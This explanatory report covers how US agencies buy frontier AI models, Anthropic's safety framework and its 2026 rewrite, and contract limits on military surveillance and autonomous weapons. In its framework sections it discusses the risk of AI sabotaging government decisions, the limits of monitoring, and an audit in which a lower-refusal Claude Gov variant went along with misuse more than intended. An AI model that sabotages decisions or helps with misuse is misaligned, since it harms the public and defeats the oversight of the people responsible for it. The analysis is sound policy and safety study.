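# AI companies as government suppliers: safety frameworks, corporate governance and conflicts of interest in self-assessment

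## What do governments buy from AI companies, and what does the seller promise?

Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, which write text and code, answer questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The best known American ones are Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini) and xAI (Grok), now part of SpaceX. The US government buys from all four. Civil servants use the models to clear backlogs of forms, programmers use them to modernise old code, and military and intelligence staff use them on classified networks. By October 2026, about 500 federal, state and local bodies used Claude, according to Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA to bring Claude to all levels* (2026).

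A vendor is a company that develops a model and sells access to it, directly or through another firm. An AI vendor usually also writes the safety rules for its own product and does most of the testing against them, which raises the question of who checks the vendor.

### What is on sale

The simplest product is chat access, which gives an agency's staff accounts on a version of the chatbot with stronger data protection than the public one. The largest example is GenAI.mil, an internal website of the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War. The department launched it with Gemini on December 9, 2025 (War Department, 2025), for an intended audience of 3 million civilian and military staff (Google Cloud, 2025). It later added versions of ChatGPT and Grok (Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*). Five months after the launch, more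 than 1.3 million people had used the site, according to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*.

Agencies that want to put a model inside their own software buy programming access instead. Their program sends text to the model and gets text back, and they pay by the token, a chunk of text a little shorter than a word. Many rent this access through a cloud provider such as Amazon or Google. Cloud services need security approval under a federal programme called FedRAMP, and approval takes a long time, so AI companies at first reached agencies through Amazon's and Microsoft's established platforms while they waited, as FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use* explains.

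AI companies also offer versions for classified work. The Pentagon grades its cloud networks by "Impact Level". Level 5 covers sensitive but unclassified material, and Levels 6 and 7 are classified. In June 2025 Anthropic announced a set of models for classified networks (*Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, 2025). They are better than ordinary Claude at intelligence documents and at the languages that matter to national security agencies, and they refuse less often when a user gives them classified material. OpenAI (2025) also offers custom national security models "on a limited basis".

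### Four routes of sale

How a model reaches an agency determines who contracts with whom and, to a large extent, whose terms apply. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement-law scholar at George Washington University, describes the possible routes in *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*, published in Washington Technology.

Governments most often buy AI through an ordinary commercial purchase. The agency signs with the vendor, or with a cloud company that resells the model, on roughly the terms any business customer would get. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal contracts, limits how far the government can depart from those terms. An agency that wants broader rights has to ask for them and often pay for them. Sometimes a vendor adds an AI feature, such as Microsoft Copilot, to software the agency already licenses, with little or no separate purchase.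 The existing licence then governs the new feature, and an agency that dislikes the AI terms would have to renegotiate the whole agreement.

The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing body, runs a catalogue called the Multiple Award Schedule. GSA settles prices and terms once, and agencies order from the list. On August 5, 2025, GSA added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. Without the schedule, agencies would ordinarily spend months negotiating their own terms, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Get Approval for Civilian Contracts* (2025). But an agency that orders from the schedule mostly has to accept GSA's terms.

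A schedule contract for AI is often with a reseller rather than the AI company. Carahsoft's *GSA OneGov Initiative* shows that an introductory offer of Claude for $1 per organisation was available only on the schedule contract of Carahsoft, a reseller. GSA had a contract with Carahsoft, the agency ordered from Carahsoft, and Carahsoft had its own arrangement with Anthropic. In November 2026 the price list in GSA's *Buy SI* still sent buyers of Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok to a reseller ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI). Under GSA's newest agreement with OpenAI, however, agencies can also buy directly from the company or through cloud marketplaces.

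ChatGPT Enterprise used to cost $191 per user a year on the schedule, a GSA spokesperson said in the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. In August 2025 GSA (2025) announced a trial price of $1 per agency, and six days later GSA (2025) announced the $1 trial offer for Claude. In autumn 2026 GSA and the two companies switched to usage-based pricing, with 50% off ChatGPT and 40% off Claude. Neither deal has a minimum purchase (for Anthropic's, see Wilkinson (2026), *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*).

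GSA can also remove a listing suddenly. On February 27, 2026, it announced that it was taking Anthropic off the schedule, on the president's orders, during the company's dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use. GSA reversed the removal after a court order by Judge Rita Lin (2026).

An Other Transaction agreement is a direct deal between an agency and a company outside the standard procurement rules. GAO, Congress's audit office, describes the two sides as starting from a "blank sheet of paper" in its report *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025). The agreements are meant to attract firms that would not accept the usual paperwork. Pentagon commitments under them grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024. GAO also found that the agreements escape some of the usual oversight, which risks reducing accountability and transparency.

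The Pentagon's best-known AI purchases are prototype awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a $200 million ceiling. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), announced them on July 14, 2025, though OpenAI's had come a month earlier. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) shows that the Pentagon committed $1,999,998 to OpenAI's award at signing, about 1% of the ceiling. HigherGov's procurement record for that award, *HQ08832590012*, still showed a total of about $2.0 million at the end of March 2026, with the end date pushed back to June 2027. HigherGov's *HQ08832590014* lists Anthropic's agreement as worth up to $1,999,998.

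So the $200 million is not a measure of income, though these two records would not show money that reached the companies through other contracts. The awards may still matter beyond the sums involved, because when a company completes a prototype that it won in competition, the Pentagon may give it the follow-on production work without a new competition. The records list both awards as competed.

The last route is through an integrator, a contractor that builds another company's model into a system it supplies to the government. The usual example is Palantir, a data-analysis firm with many military customers. In November 2024 it began offering Claude inside one of its Level 6 systems, which runs on Amazon's cloud, according to Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024). The agency contracts with Palantir, which has a separate commercial agreement with Anthropic, so the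 AI company need not have any contract with the agency. Defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude this way for about eight months before the Pentagon made its own award to Anthropic, according to the court's account of the facts in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*.

A vendor can use every route at once. By late 2025 Anthropic was selling through Amazon's cloud, on the schedule through Carahsoft, directly to the Pentagon and inside Palantir's software. Tillipman (2026) argues in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon may not fully determine how people in the field use Claude through an integrator such as Palantir, because the integrator's contracts have their own terms.

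### Three kinds of promise

Vendors make promises about safety in three kinds of document, and it matters a lot which one a given promise is in.

A frontier safety framework is a company's published rules for testing its most capable models for severe risks, such as help with making biological weapons, and for deciding what safeguards those models need. The company writes the framework, can revise it, and uses it to judge whether a model is safe to build and whether it is safe to release. The company also normally makes the release decision. In at least one large exception, Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models from all users after a government order on June 12, 2026, as the German broadcaster DW reported.

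A usage policy is the vendor's list of what customers may and may not do with the model. Anthropic's users agree not to use Claude in certain "risky ways", including ones for which the company thinks the model is not ready. When OpenAI announced its Pentagon pilot in June 2025, it said every use had to be consistent with its usage policies. Vendors back up these rules with a set of technical safeguards around a working model, known in the field as a safety stack. It includes training that makes the model refuse some requests, classifiers (programs that flag suspect text) and monitoring.

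Only the contract is enforceable, so a usage policy binds an agency only if a contract includes it, and that depends on the route of sale. In a commercial purchase, the policy is normally included by default as part of the vendor's standard terms. If GSA accepted it for the schedule, an individual agency generally cannot override it. In an Other Transaction agreement, the policy's force depends on what the two sides negotiated. An agency that buys through an integrator may never have agreed to the policy directly. The government can also insist on an "any lawful use" term, which lets it use a model for any lawful purpose without further vendor limits. The Pentagon's demand for such a term led to its break with Anthropic in February 2026.

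Suppose an agency wants to use a chat model to sort location data it has bought into profiles of citizens. A safety framework will probably not settle whether this is allowed, since any competent model can do the work and the harm comes from how the model is used. The usage policy may well forbid it, but the contract determines whether the agency has to follow that policy.

Even a promise in a contract can be slow to enforce. Tillipman points out that under standard federal contracts, a company that objects to something the government does typically has to keep performing and file a claim afterwards, usually for money. Other Transaction agreements fall outside the law that sets up this claims process, so the only remedies are the ones the parties wrote in. Outsiders often cannot read what a contract says. When the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for its classified networks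 in May 2026, it disclosed almost nothing about their terms except that they allow "lawful operational use", and Senator Warren (2026) wrote to ask for the full wording.

### Maker, seller and assessor

In a self-assessment, an AI company judges how risky its own model is and whether the safeguards are good enough. It is in a similar position to a garage that certifies the used cars it sells as roadworthy.

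A person has a conflict of interest when they are supposed to give an honest answer but stand to gain from a particular one. A garage owner who inspects the cars he sells has a conflict even if he is scrupulous, because he loses a sale when a car fails. US procurement law uses the term "organizational conflict of interest" when a contractor's other interests could bias its work or give it an unfair advantage.

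Anthropic developed the Claude Gov models, sold them to national security agencies and vouched for them, saying they "underwent the same rigorous safety testing as all of our Claude models". It gave no test results in the announcement and named no outside tester. The models' lower rate of refusals is a change to a safeguard. The change may be sensible, since a model that refuses to work with every secret document is of little use to an intelligence analyst, but the company that vouched for the result was also selling it. Any vendor that tests its own models and sells them to the government is in the same position.

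The government does some checking before it buys. FedRAMP approval covers whether a cloud service protects the data agencies put into it, but it does not test what the model can do or what it will refuse.

### Main events, 2025–2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| June 6, 2025 | Anthropic announces Claude Gov for classified networks | Anthropic |
| June 16, 2025 | The Pentagon announces OpenAI's prototype agreement, with a $200 million ceiling | Department of Defense |
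| July 14, 2025 | The Pentagon announces awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a $200 million ceiling | CDAO |
| August 5, 2025 | GSA adds Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to its schedule | GSA |
| August 6, 2025 | GSA announces ChatGPT Enterprise at $1 per agency | GSA |
| August 12, 2025 | GSA announces Claude at $1 for all three branches of government | GSA |
| December 9, 2025 | The Pentagon launches GenAI.mil with Gemini | War Department |
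| January 2026 | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders "any lawful use" terms into the Pentagon's AI contracts within 180 days | Tillipman |
| February 27, 2026 | The Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk, a finding that lets it exclude the company's products; President Trump tells all agencies to stop using them; OpenAI announces its own Pentagon deal hours later | Tillipman |
| March 26, 2026 | A federal judge in California orders a return to the position before February 27 | Lin |
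| April 8, 2026 | News that another federal court has denied Anthropic's motion to lift the supply chain risk label | Warren |
| May 1, 2026 | The Pentagon announces agreements with eight companies for its classified networks; Anthropic is not among them | War Department |
| June 12, 2026 | The government orders restrictions on Anthropic's two most advanced models; about two weeks later it lets some operators of critical infrastructure have one of them back | DW |
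| September 10, 2026 | GSA announces usage-based pricing for ChatGPT, to start on October 1 | GSA |
| October 27, 2026 | GSA and Anthropic agree a 40% discount for federal, state, local, tribal and territorial governments | Anthropic |
| November 25, 2026 | GSA updates its AI price list, with products from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Perplexity and xAI | GSA |

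## Do the companies' safety frameworks cover government work?

AI companies judge their own models against their frontier safety frameworks, so a government buyer needs to know whether the framework covers the version it is buying. Anthropic's framework covers its government models in part. The company included its classified models in its first risk report, but it tested them less thoroughly than its main commercial models and did not require one of its main safeguards on them. The framework mostly deals with misuse by terrorists and loss of control over models, and hardly addresses harm that a lawful government customer might do.

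Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the Centre for the Governance of AI's research blog, that eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, did so within a few months (Anthropic, 2026). Many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, so it is the natural one to examine in detail. But each company words its framework differently, so an answer about Anthropic's classified models may not hold for OpenAI's or Google's.

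### How a framework works, step by step

For biological weapons, for example, Anthropic starts with a threat model, which is an account of how the harm could come about. In this one, a person or small group with few resources uses Claude to obtain a known chemical or biological weapon.

The company then sets a capability threshold, which describes what a model would have to be able to do for the risk to become serious. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (effective July 8, 2026), a model reaches this threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such a weapon and use it.

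Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, describes a trial in which participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group could use the internet but not Claude, and another had a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The internet group scored 25%, and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. With the weaker Claude Sonnet 4, the score was 42%, or 1.7 times the internet group's score. Anthropic had set 2.8 times as the level that would call for stronger safeguards. Opus 4 was below that level, and every participant had critical failures, but Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them.

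The company calls these safeguards AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). They include classifiers that check the model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous answers as the model produces them. Anthropic vets users who need an exemption from the classifiers and pays outsiders up to $45,000 for finding a new all-purpose way around them. It also has extra security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

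Finally, someone has to decide whether all this is enough and record why. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make that decision, and the company publishes its reasoning with some redactions.

Testing is the weak step. Claude now passes most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high. The company supported a long trial in a real laboratory, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies end, more powerful models are available.

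### The February 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's old framework was a set of promises that if a model could do a certain dangerous thing, the company would have certain safeguards in place before going further. The *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the framework "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Most readers took this to mean the company would pause if it had to.

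Version 3.0, released on February 24, 2026, dropped that language. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. The table summarizes the two lists in version 3.4.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation to the industry |
|---|---|---|
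| Help with known chemical or biological weapons | Keep the ASL-3 protections or better ones | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help with new chemical or biological weapons | Extend protections of at least that strength to more uses, and share the main threats with policymakers | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security near RAND's Level 4 |
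| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Describe the models' capabilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the overall risk in risk reports | Make a strong argument that the AI will not carry out sabotage that greatly raises the odds of a later catastrophe |
| Automated research in key fields | Run ambitious security projects, log all critical development work, test alignment and publish an externally reviewed risk report | Make a strong argument that covers state-backed users, malicious insiders (the chief executive included) and the AI itself |

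Level 4, a standard from the research organisation RAND, would protect a model's weights against theft by state-level attackers. Williams and Freund note that this standard now appears only among the recommendations. The rewrite weakened promises about future models but left the existing ASL-3 protections in place.

Anthropic's main reason for the change is a collective action problem. If one careful company pauses development to build safeguards while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the best models. Some of the old requirements may also have been unachievable. RAND describes its highest security level, Level 5, as "currently not possible". Another reason, according to Williams and Freund, is that the old rules gave Anthropic an incentive to deny that a model had crossed a threshold, since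 admitting it could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause.

Anthropic replaced the pause with two kinds of document. One is a risk report, due every three to six months, which describes what the models can do, which safeguards are in place, how large the remaining risk is and whether the benefits justify it. The company has to discuss the absolute risk and, if it relies on a comparison with other companies' models, the marginal risk, meaning the risk its own models add when those others already exist. In February it rated the risk from sabotage by AI and from known weapons as "very low but not negligible", from automated research as "very low", and from new weapons as low but with substantial uncertainty.

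The next report came out on August 14. In it, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models and disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off for eleven months on 133 million exchanges with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The blogger thezvi had doubted that such reports would be worth much, but in *Anthropic Risk Report* he said he had changed his mind because the company was revealing alarming things it did not have to disclose.

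The other new document is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of nonbinding goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic grades its own progress and says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it cannot reach it. According to its updates page (Anthropic, 2026), it had met two of the goals by April 2. It had launched its "moonshot" security projects and finished an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards.

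### Four revisions in four months

Anthropic has revised the framework repeatedly since the rewrite. Versions 3.1 (April 2) and 3.4 (July 8) both changed the threshold for automated research, which has been hard to define. Version 3.0 had set it at a model that could "compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into a single year". This could mean doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the rate of progress, and Anthropic settled on the rate of progress.

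Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power as the year before and their methods become three times as efficient, for a 9-fold gain overall. Two such years in one would give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling what goes into research could produce a much smaller gain. In version 3.4, Anthropic added that a model does not cross this threshold if AI is only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, so that the overall pace of progress stays the same. A model can also cross the threshold by replacing all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

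The policy requires an external review only when a risk report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and is so heavily redacted that readers cannot judge its conclusions. A stricter definition of the threshold can therefore delay when a review becomes compulsory. Version 3.2, of April 29, partly made up for this by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a role in the company's governance, ask for a review at any time.

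Version 3.3, of May 26, redefined the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. The threshold now depends on whether a model could stand in for the small number of world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. thezvi thinks this is a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that path. Version 3.4 reduced the group that must see a risk report in full from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. Anthropic's reason was that some information is too sensitive to circulate widely in a fast-growing company. In the same version, it promised to disclose every redaction in the public text, at least in general terms.

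### What happens when competitors do less

Anthropic has always left itself some room to respond to less careful rivals. In 2023 it could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, it could lower its safeguards if another company had passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. It said it would then also press the US government to act. Williams and Freund point out that this clause, which was in a footnote, made all the old commitments conditional in principle.

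Before the rewrite, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if others did not match them. It now starts from a lower level and goes higher if others do, or if it has a clear lead. An appendix to its policy sets out the conditions. If Anthropic has a model past the automated-research threshold, or soon will, and it is clear that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all the competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will delay until its overall protection matches or exceeds theirs. If one competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, but will not necessarily delay until it has.

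The company concedes that it will often not know enough about its rivals to tell which scenario applies. It can still go ahead with a risky model partly on the ground that others are no safer. In that case, both the board and the Trust must approve the risk report.

Anthropic may hold back from stronger safeguards when competitors do, but it has promised to keep the ASL-3 protections regardless. The company can change that promise, as it can the rest of the policy.

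### Should the author of a rule be able to rewrite it?

Williams and Freund at first viewed the rewrite rather negatively but came to see it more favourably. They say Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise to pause and actually pause, and fall behind. It could keep the promise but invoke the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and offer something else. They prefer the third option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment that nobody will honour. They also value Anthropic's account of the models it uses internally, which they say no other frontier company provides in a structured way.

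Their worries are still serious. A company that breaks a promise to pause draws scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators, but one that publicly reports that the risk is too high and then goes ahead will probably not get the same reaction. Other developers may cite Anthropic's example to weaken their own commitments without offering any new transparency in return. Anthropic also still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

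Some people had understood Anthropic's earlier policy as a binding commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledges in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself irrevocably, although the company had always been able to revise the policy. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls that in almost every conversation about the policy, Anthropic employees presented it as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi says that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

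In his later post on the August report, thezvi predicts that from now on, if a model crosses a threshold in a way that looks harmless, frontier companies will change the threshold or find some other way to ignore it. He also expects them to treat an obviously dangerous model as if it had crossed the threshold, even if it is technically below it. On this view, a framework reflects fairly well how a company thinks but is a poor guide to what it will do in a particular case.

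The argument from honesty is a convincing reason not to make promises that one company cannot afford to keep alone, such as security against the best state hackers. It is a weaker reason to leave out less demanding ones. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals, or a board vote before releasing models above a certain capability. Neither promise would depend on what competitors do.

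A government customer may get no advance notice when Anthropic changes its safety framework. The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, the board approves them after consulting the Trust, and the company publishes the new version on or before the day it takes effect. An agency that bought Claude in early February 2026 because of the pause commitment would have lost that commitment within the month, without any change to its contract.

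### Government models under the framework

Anthropic's policy has no clause on classified networks. Each risk report must cover all "publicly deployed" models, plus internal models that could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, does not clearly belong to either group, because its users are outside the company but need a security clearance. Anthropic may include other models voluntarily, and did so with Claude Gov in February, but it could probably leave Claude Gov out of a later report without breaking the policy.

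Anthropic's framework covers internal use more fully. According to thezvi, the August report covered two models that Anthropic had not released, one of them somewhat more capable than its Mythos 5. If the company finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of those kinds than any model it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. It does not have to do this for an internal model whose only new danger is that it could help with weapons.

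In February, Anthropic disclosed that its main Claude Gov model was a variant of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with light extra training to make it refuse less often in classified settings. In an automated audit, in which another AI model probed its behaviour in simulated situations, it cooperated significantly more often with tasks that would ordinarily count as misuse, in some cases beyond what the company had intended. There was little or no change in deception and sabotage. For everything else, Anthropic relied on its fuller assessment of the ordinary Sonnet 4.5, reasoning that light extra training was unlikely to change much. Its inventory listed the alignment of the other Claude Gov models as "unknown".

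That reasoning is plausible for sabotage, the threat the audit addressed. It is less reassuring about misuse, where the extra training changed the model's behaviour more than Anthropic wanted. The February account is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement at the launch of Claude Gov in June 2025 that the models had gone through the same testing as all its others. However, the two statements concern different generations of the model, so they do not strictly contradict each other.

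The model's safeguards also differed. Sonnet 4.5 is capable enough to need ASL-3 protections, and a variant gets the same label as the model it comes from. But Anthropic was willing to supply Claude Gov without the real-time classifiers, relying on the government's vetting of users and on isolated, accredited networks. It grants exemptions elsewhere, including up to 10,000 for one large life sciences company and a few hundred for other users. For Claude Gov, the only limit was computing capacity, and Anthropic noted that millions of people hold the relevant clearances.

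All this is consistent with the current policy, which lists exemptions for trusted users among the ASL-3 protections. It is less clear whether Anthropic had met the October 2024 version, which called for "a combination of access controls and monitoring" when the company supplied a model to trusted users under lighter safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic did not monitor how agencies used Claude Gov, so the answer may depend on whether an agency's monitoring of its own network counts.

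The policy has one provision relevant to government deals, which requires the Responsible Scaling Officer to review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. A large defence contract would presumably qualify, but the review is limited to whether the deal is consistent with the policy, which does not cover most government uses.

### Harm by a lawful customer

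Anthropic limits its framework to the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on social effects. Governments appear in the framework mainly as attackers who might steal a model and as places where a misaligned model could do damage.

In the February report, Anthropic takes seriously the possibility that Claude might sabotage decisions in a major government. It thinks this is unlikely, because Claude shows no sign of having such goals and governments are slow to hand important work to new technology. But Anthropic has little insight into how governments use Claude, which makes realistic testing before release harder, and it rates monitoring as only a weak protection. It also assumes that no major government relies on Claude so heavily that the model could strongly influence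 high-stakes decisions. Anthropic says that credible evidence of any language model in such a role, in a government where Claude is deployed, would cast doubt on its assessment. Wide use of the Pentagon's GenAI.mil makes the assumption harder to check, but does not show that a model has such a role.

Anthropic pays much less attention to what a government might choose to do with an obedient model. It comes closest in discussing automated research, where it warns that an authoritarian regime with a runaway lead in AI could gain great power "to wage war, surveil citizens". It also recommends that developers of such advanced models show that no user, even one backed by a leading state, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. A friendly government could count as such a user. But this is a recommendation to the industry, and it applies to a level of capability that Anthropic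 judged in February its models had not reached.

Surveillance with today's models, such as profiling citizens from purchased location data, falls outside all four thresholds, and so do cyber operations. Williams and Freund note that the rewrite removed references to cyber operations, though they had only ever been a capability under "active assessment". thezvi finds the omission odd even for a framework about catastrophes. The rewrite also removed nuclear and radiological weapons. Anthropic's reason, given in February, was that lack of materials holds back would-be builders of these weapons more than lack of knowledge does. It added that it was working with the US Department of Energy on nuclear risks. That reasoning applies to a terrorist group but not to a nuclear-armed government, which already has the materials.

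Anthropic's thresholds, tests and risk reports have almost no bearing on the military uses that led to its dispute with the Pentagon, because it leaves those uses to another document. That is sensible, since testing a model's capabilities can't show whether a particular use is lawful.

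## What limits do vendors place on government use, and what do the contract words do?

Vendors set limits on military use in their usage policies, and the best-known companies had been loosening those limits for two years before the Pentagon demanded an end to them. OpenAI's policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company deleted those words but kept a ban on developing weapons. In June 2024 Anthropic began making exceptions that let selected government agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence. After its staff protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It dropped the promise in February 2025 (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*).

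Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then moved to remove the remaining limits. In the Department of War's (2026) AI strategy memo of January 9, he ordered officials to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by July 8. He also wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

The order on contracts takes away a vendor's right to object to a lawful use. Tillipman thinks one can reasonably read the sentence about models as also covering technical safeguards, since a model that refuses a lawful request because of its maker's policy also limits what the military can do. Hegseth's reasons were mostly about speed. He wanted the newest models in military use within 30 days of their public release, and he ordered a board that could waive any requirement not found in a statute.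 He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". GSA has since proposed a similar contract term for civilian agencies.

### Anthropic's two exceptions

Claude was at that time the only model on the military's most sensitive classified systems, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). Anthropic was willing to let the Pentagon use it for almost everything. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) lists intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the existing uses. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted to keep two exceptions, for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no human involved. He said the company's Pentagon contracts had never covered either use.

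He defends the two exceptions on different grounds. He thinks fully autonomous weapons may one day be vital to national defence, but that today's models are too unreliable to run them. This limit could therefore lapse as models improve. Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability, but he says the Pentagon did not accept. He objects to mass surveillance because he considers it incompatible with democratic values, and a more reliable model would only make it easier.

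Both exceptions are narrow. Tillipman recounts a Washington Post report that Claude was generating proposed targets for the American campaign in Iran through Palantir's Maven Smart System. Anthropic's limit on weapons does not prohibit that use as long as a human decides whether to strike.

According to DW, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell wrote that the military had "no interest" in either of the uses Anthropic wanted to rule out: mass surveillance of Americans, which he said "is illegal", and autonomous weapons that work without human involvement. If so, it is puzzling at first that the two sides could not agree.

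Much of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon seems to come from what each meant by surveillance. If mass surveillance is illegal by definition, then analyzing records the government bought lawfully is not mass surveillance. According to Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks*, Anthropic wanted the contract to bar the bulk collection of Americans' public information, including location, web browsing and financial data from brokers, and the Pentagon refused. The Pentagon offered compromise wording shortly before its deadline, but an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that it came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will".

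The two sides also disagreed about who would apply the limits. Anthropic reportedly wanted outright prohibitions that it could enforce itself, even against a use the government considered lawful. It refused the Pentagon's terms, and the Pentagon moved to exclude it.

### What OpenAI's clauses prohibit

OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" and said it had kept Anthropic's two limits and added another. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes several clauses from the contract, so outsiders can compare the company's "red lines" with the contract wording.

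| OpenAI's red line | What the published clauses prohibit |
|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | Intentional domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| No directing of autonomous weapons | Independently directing them where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| No high-stakes automated decisions | Taking over decisions for which the same authorities require a human's approval |

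The clauses on weapons and automated decisions are narrower than the red lines, because they apply only where an existing rule already requires human involvement. No law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons, as Warren points out, so the weapons clause depends on policy, mainly an internal rule called Directive 3000.09. The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to a Department of Defense summary. That leaves open what is appropriate, and "judgment" could be looser than "control". When the department revised the directive in 2023, Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

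The Pentagon can also change its policy. In April 2026 it approved new guidance on choosing targets, which foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says future wars may require completely autonomous systems, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. In June, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that "autonomous weapons" has no agreed meaning.

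OpenAI says such changes would not matter because its contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today". If so, the contract does more than restate the law, because it would hold the Pentagon to the old rules even after new ones came in. The published text supports this reading only in part. Tillipman notes in Washington Technology that the text cites the directive by date, January 25, 2023, but that whether the old rules would still apply depends on wording OpenAI has not published. The date appears in a sentence about testing, while the ban on directing weapons refers only to "law, regulation, or Department policy", without a date.

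OpenAI has a better argument about weapons. Its models run only in the cloud, and it argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself. This probably does rule out a drone with ChatGPT on board, though a Google researcher told Nolan that current language models are too large and slow for that anyway. But a model on a distant server could still pick targets for other systems to attack, so the wording of the contract still matters.

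The first version of OpenAI's surveillance clause, from February, barred "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information". Critics pointed out that location records sold by brokers are arguably not private, and that monitoring under any set of rules is arguably not unconstrained. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, users boycotted ChatGPT, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". On March 2 the company announced two additional sentences for the clause.

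Under the first, the Pentagon may not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals, "consistent with applicable laws". The second records the Pentagon's understanding that this rules out deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". This is an improvement because the new text names the kind of data at the centre of the dispute with Anthropic.

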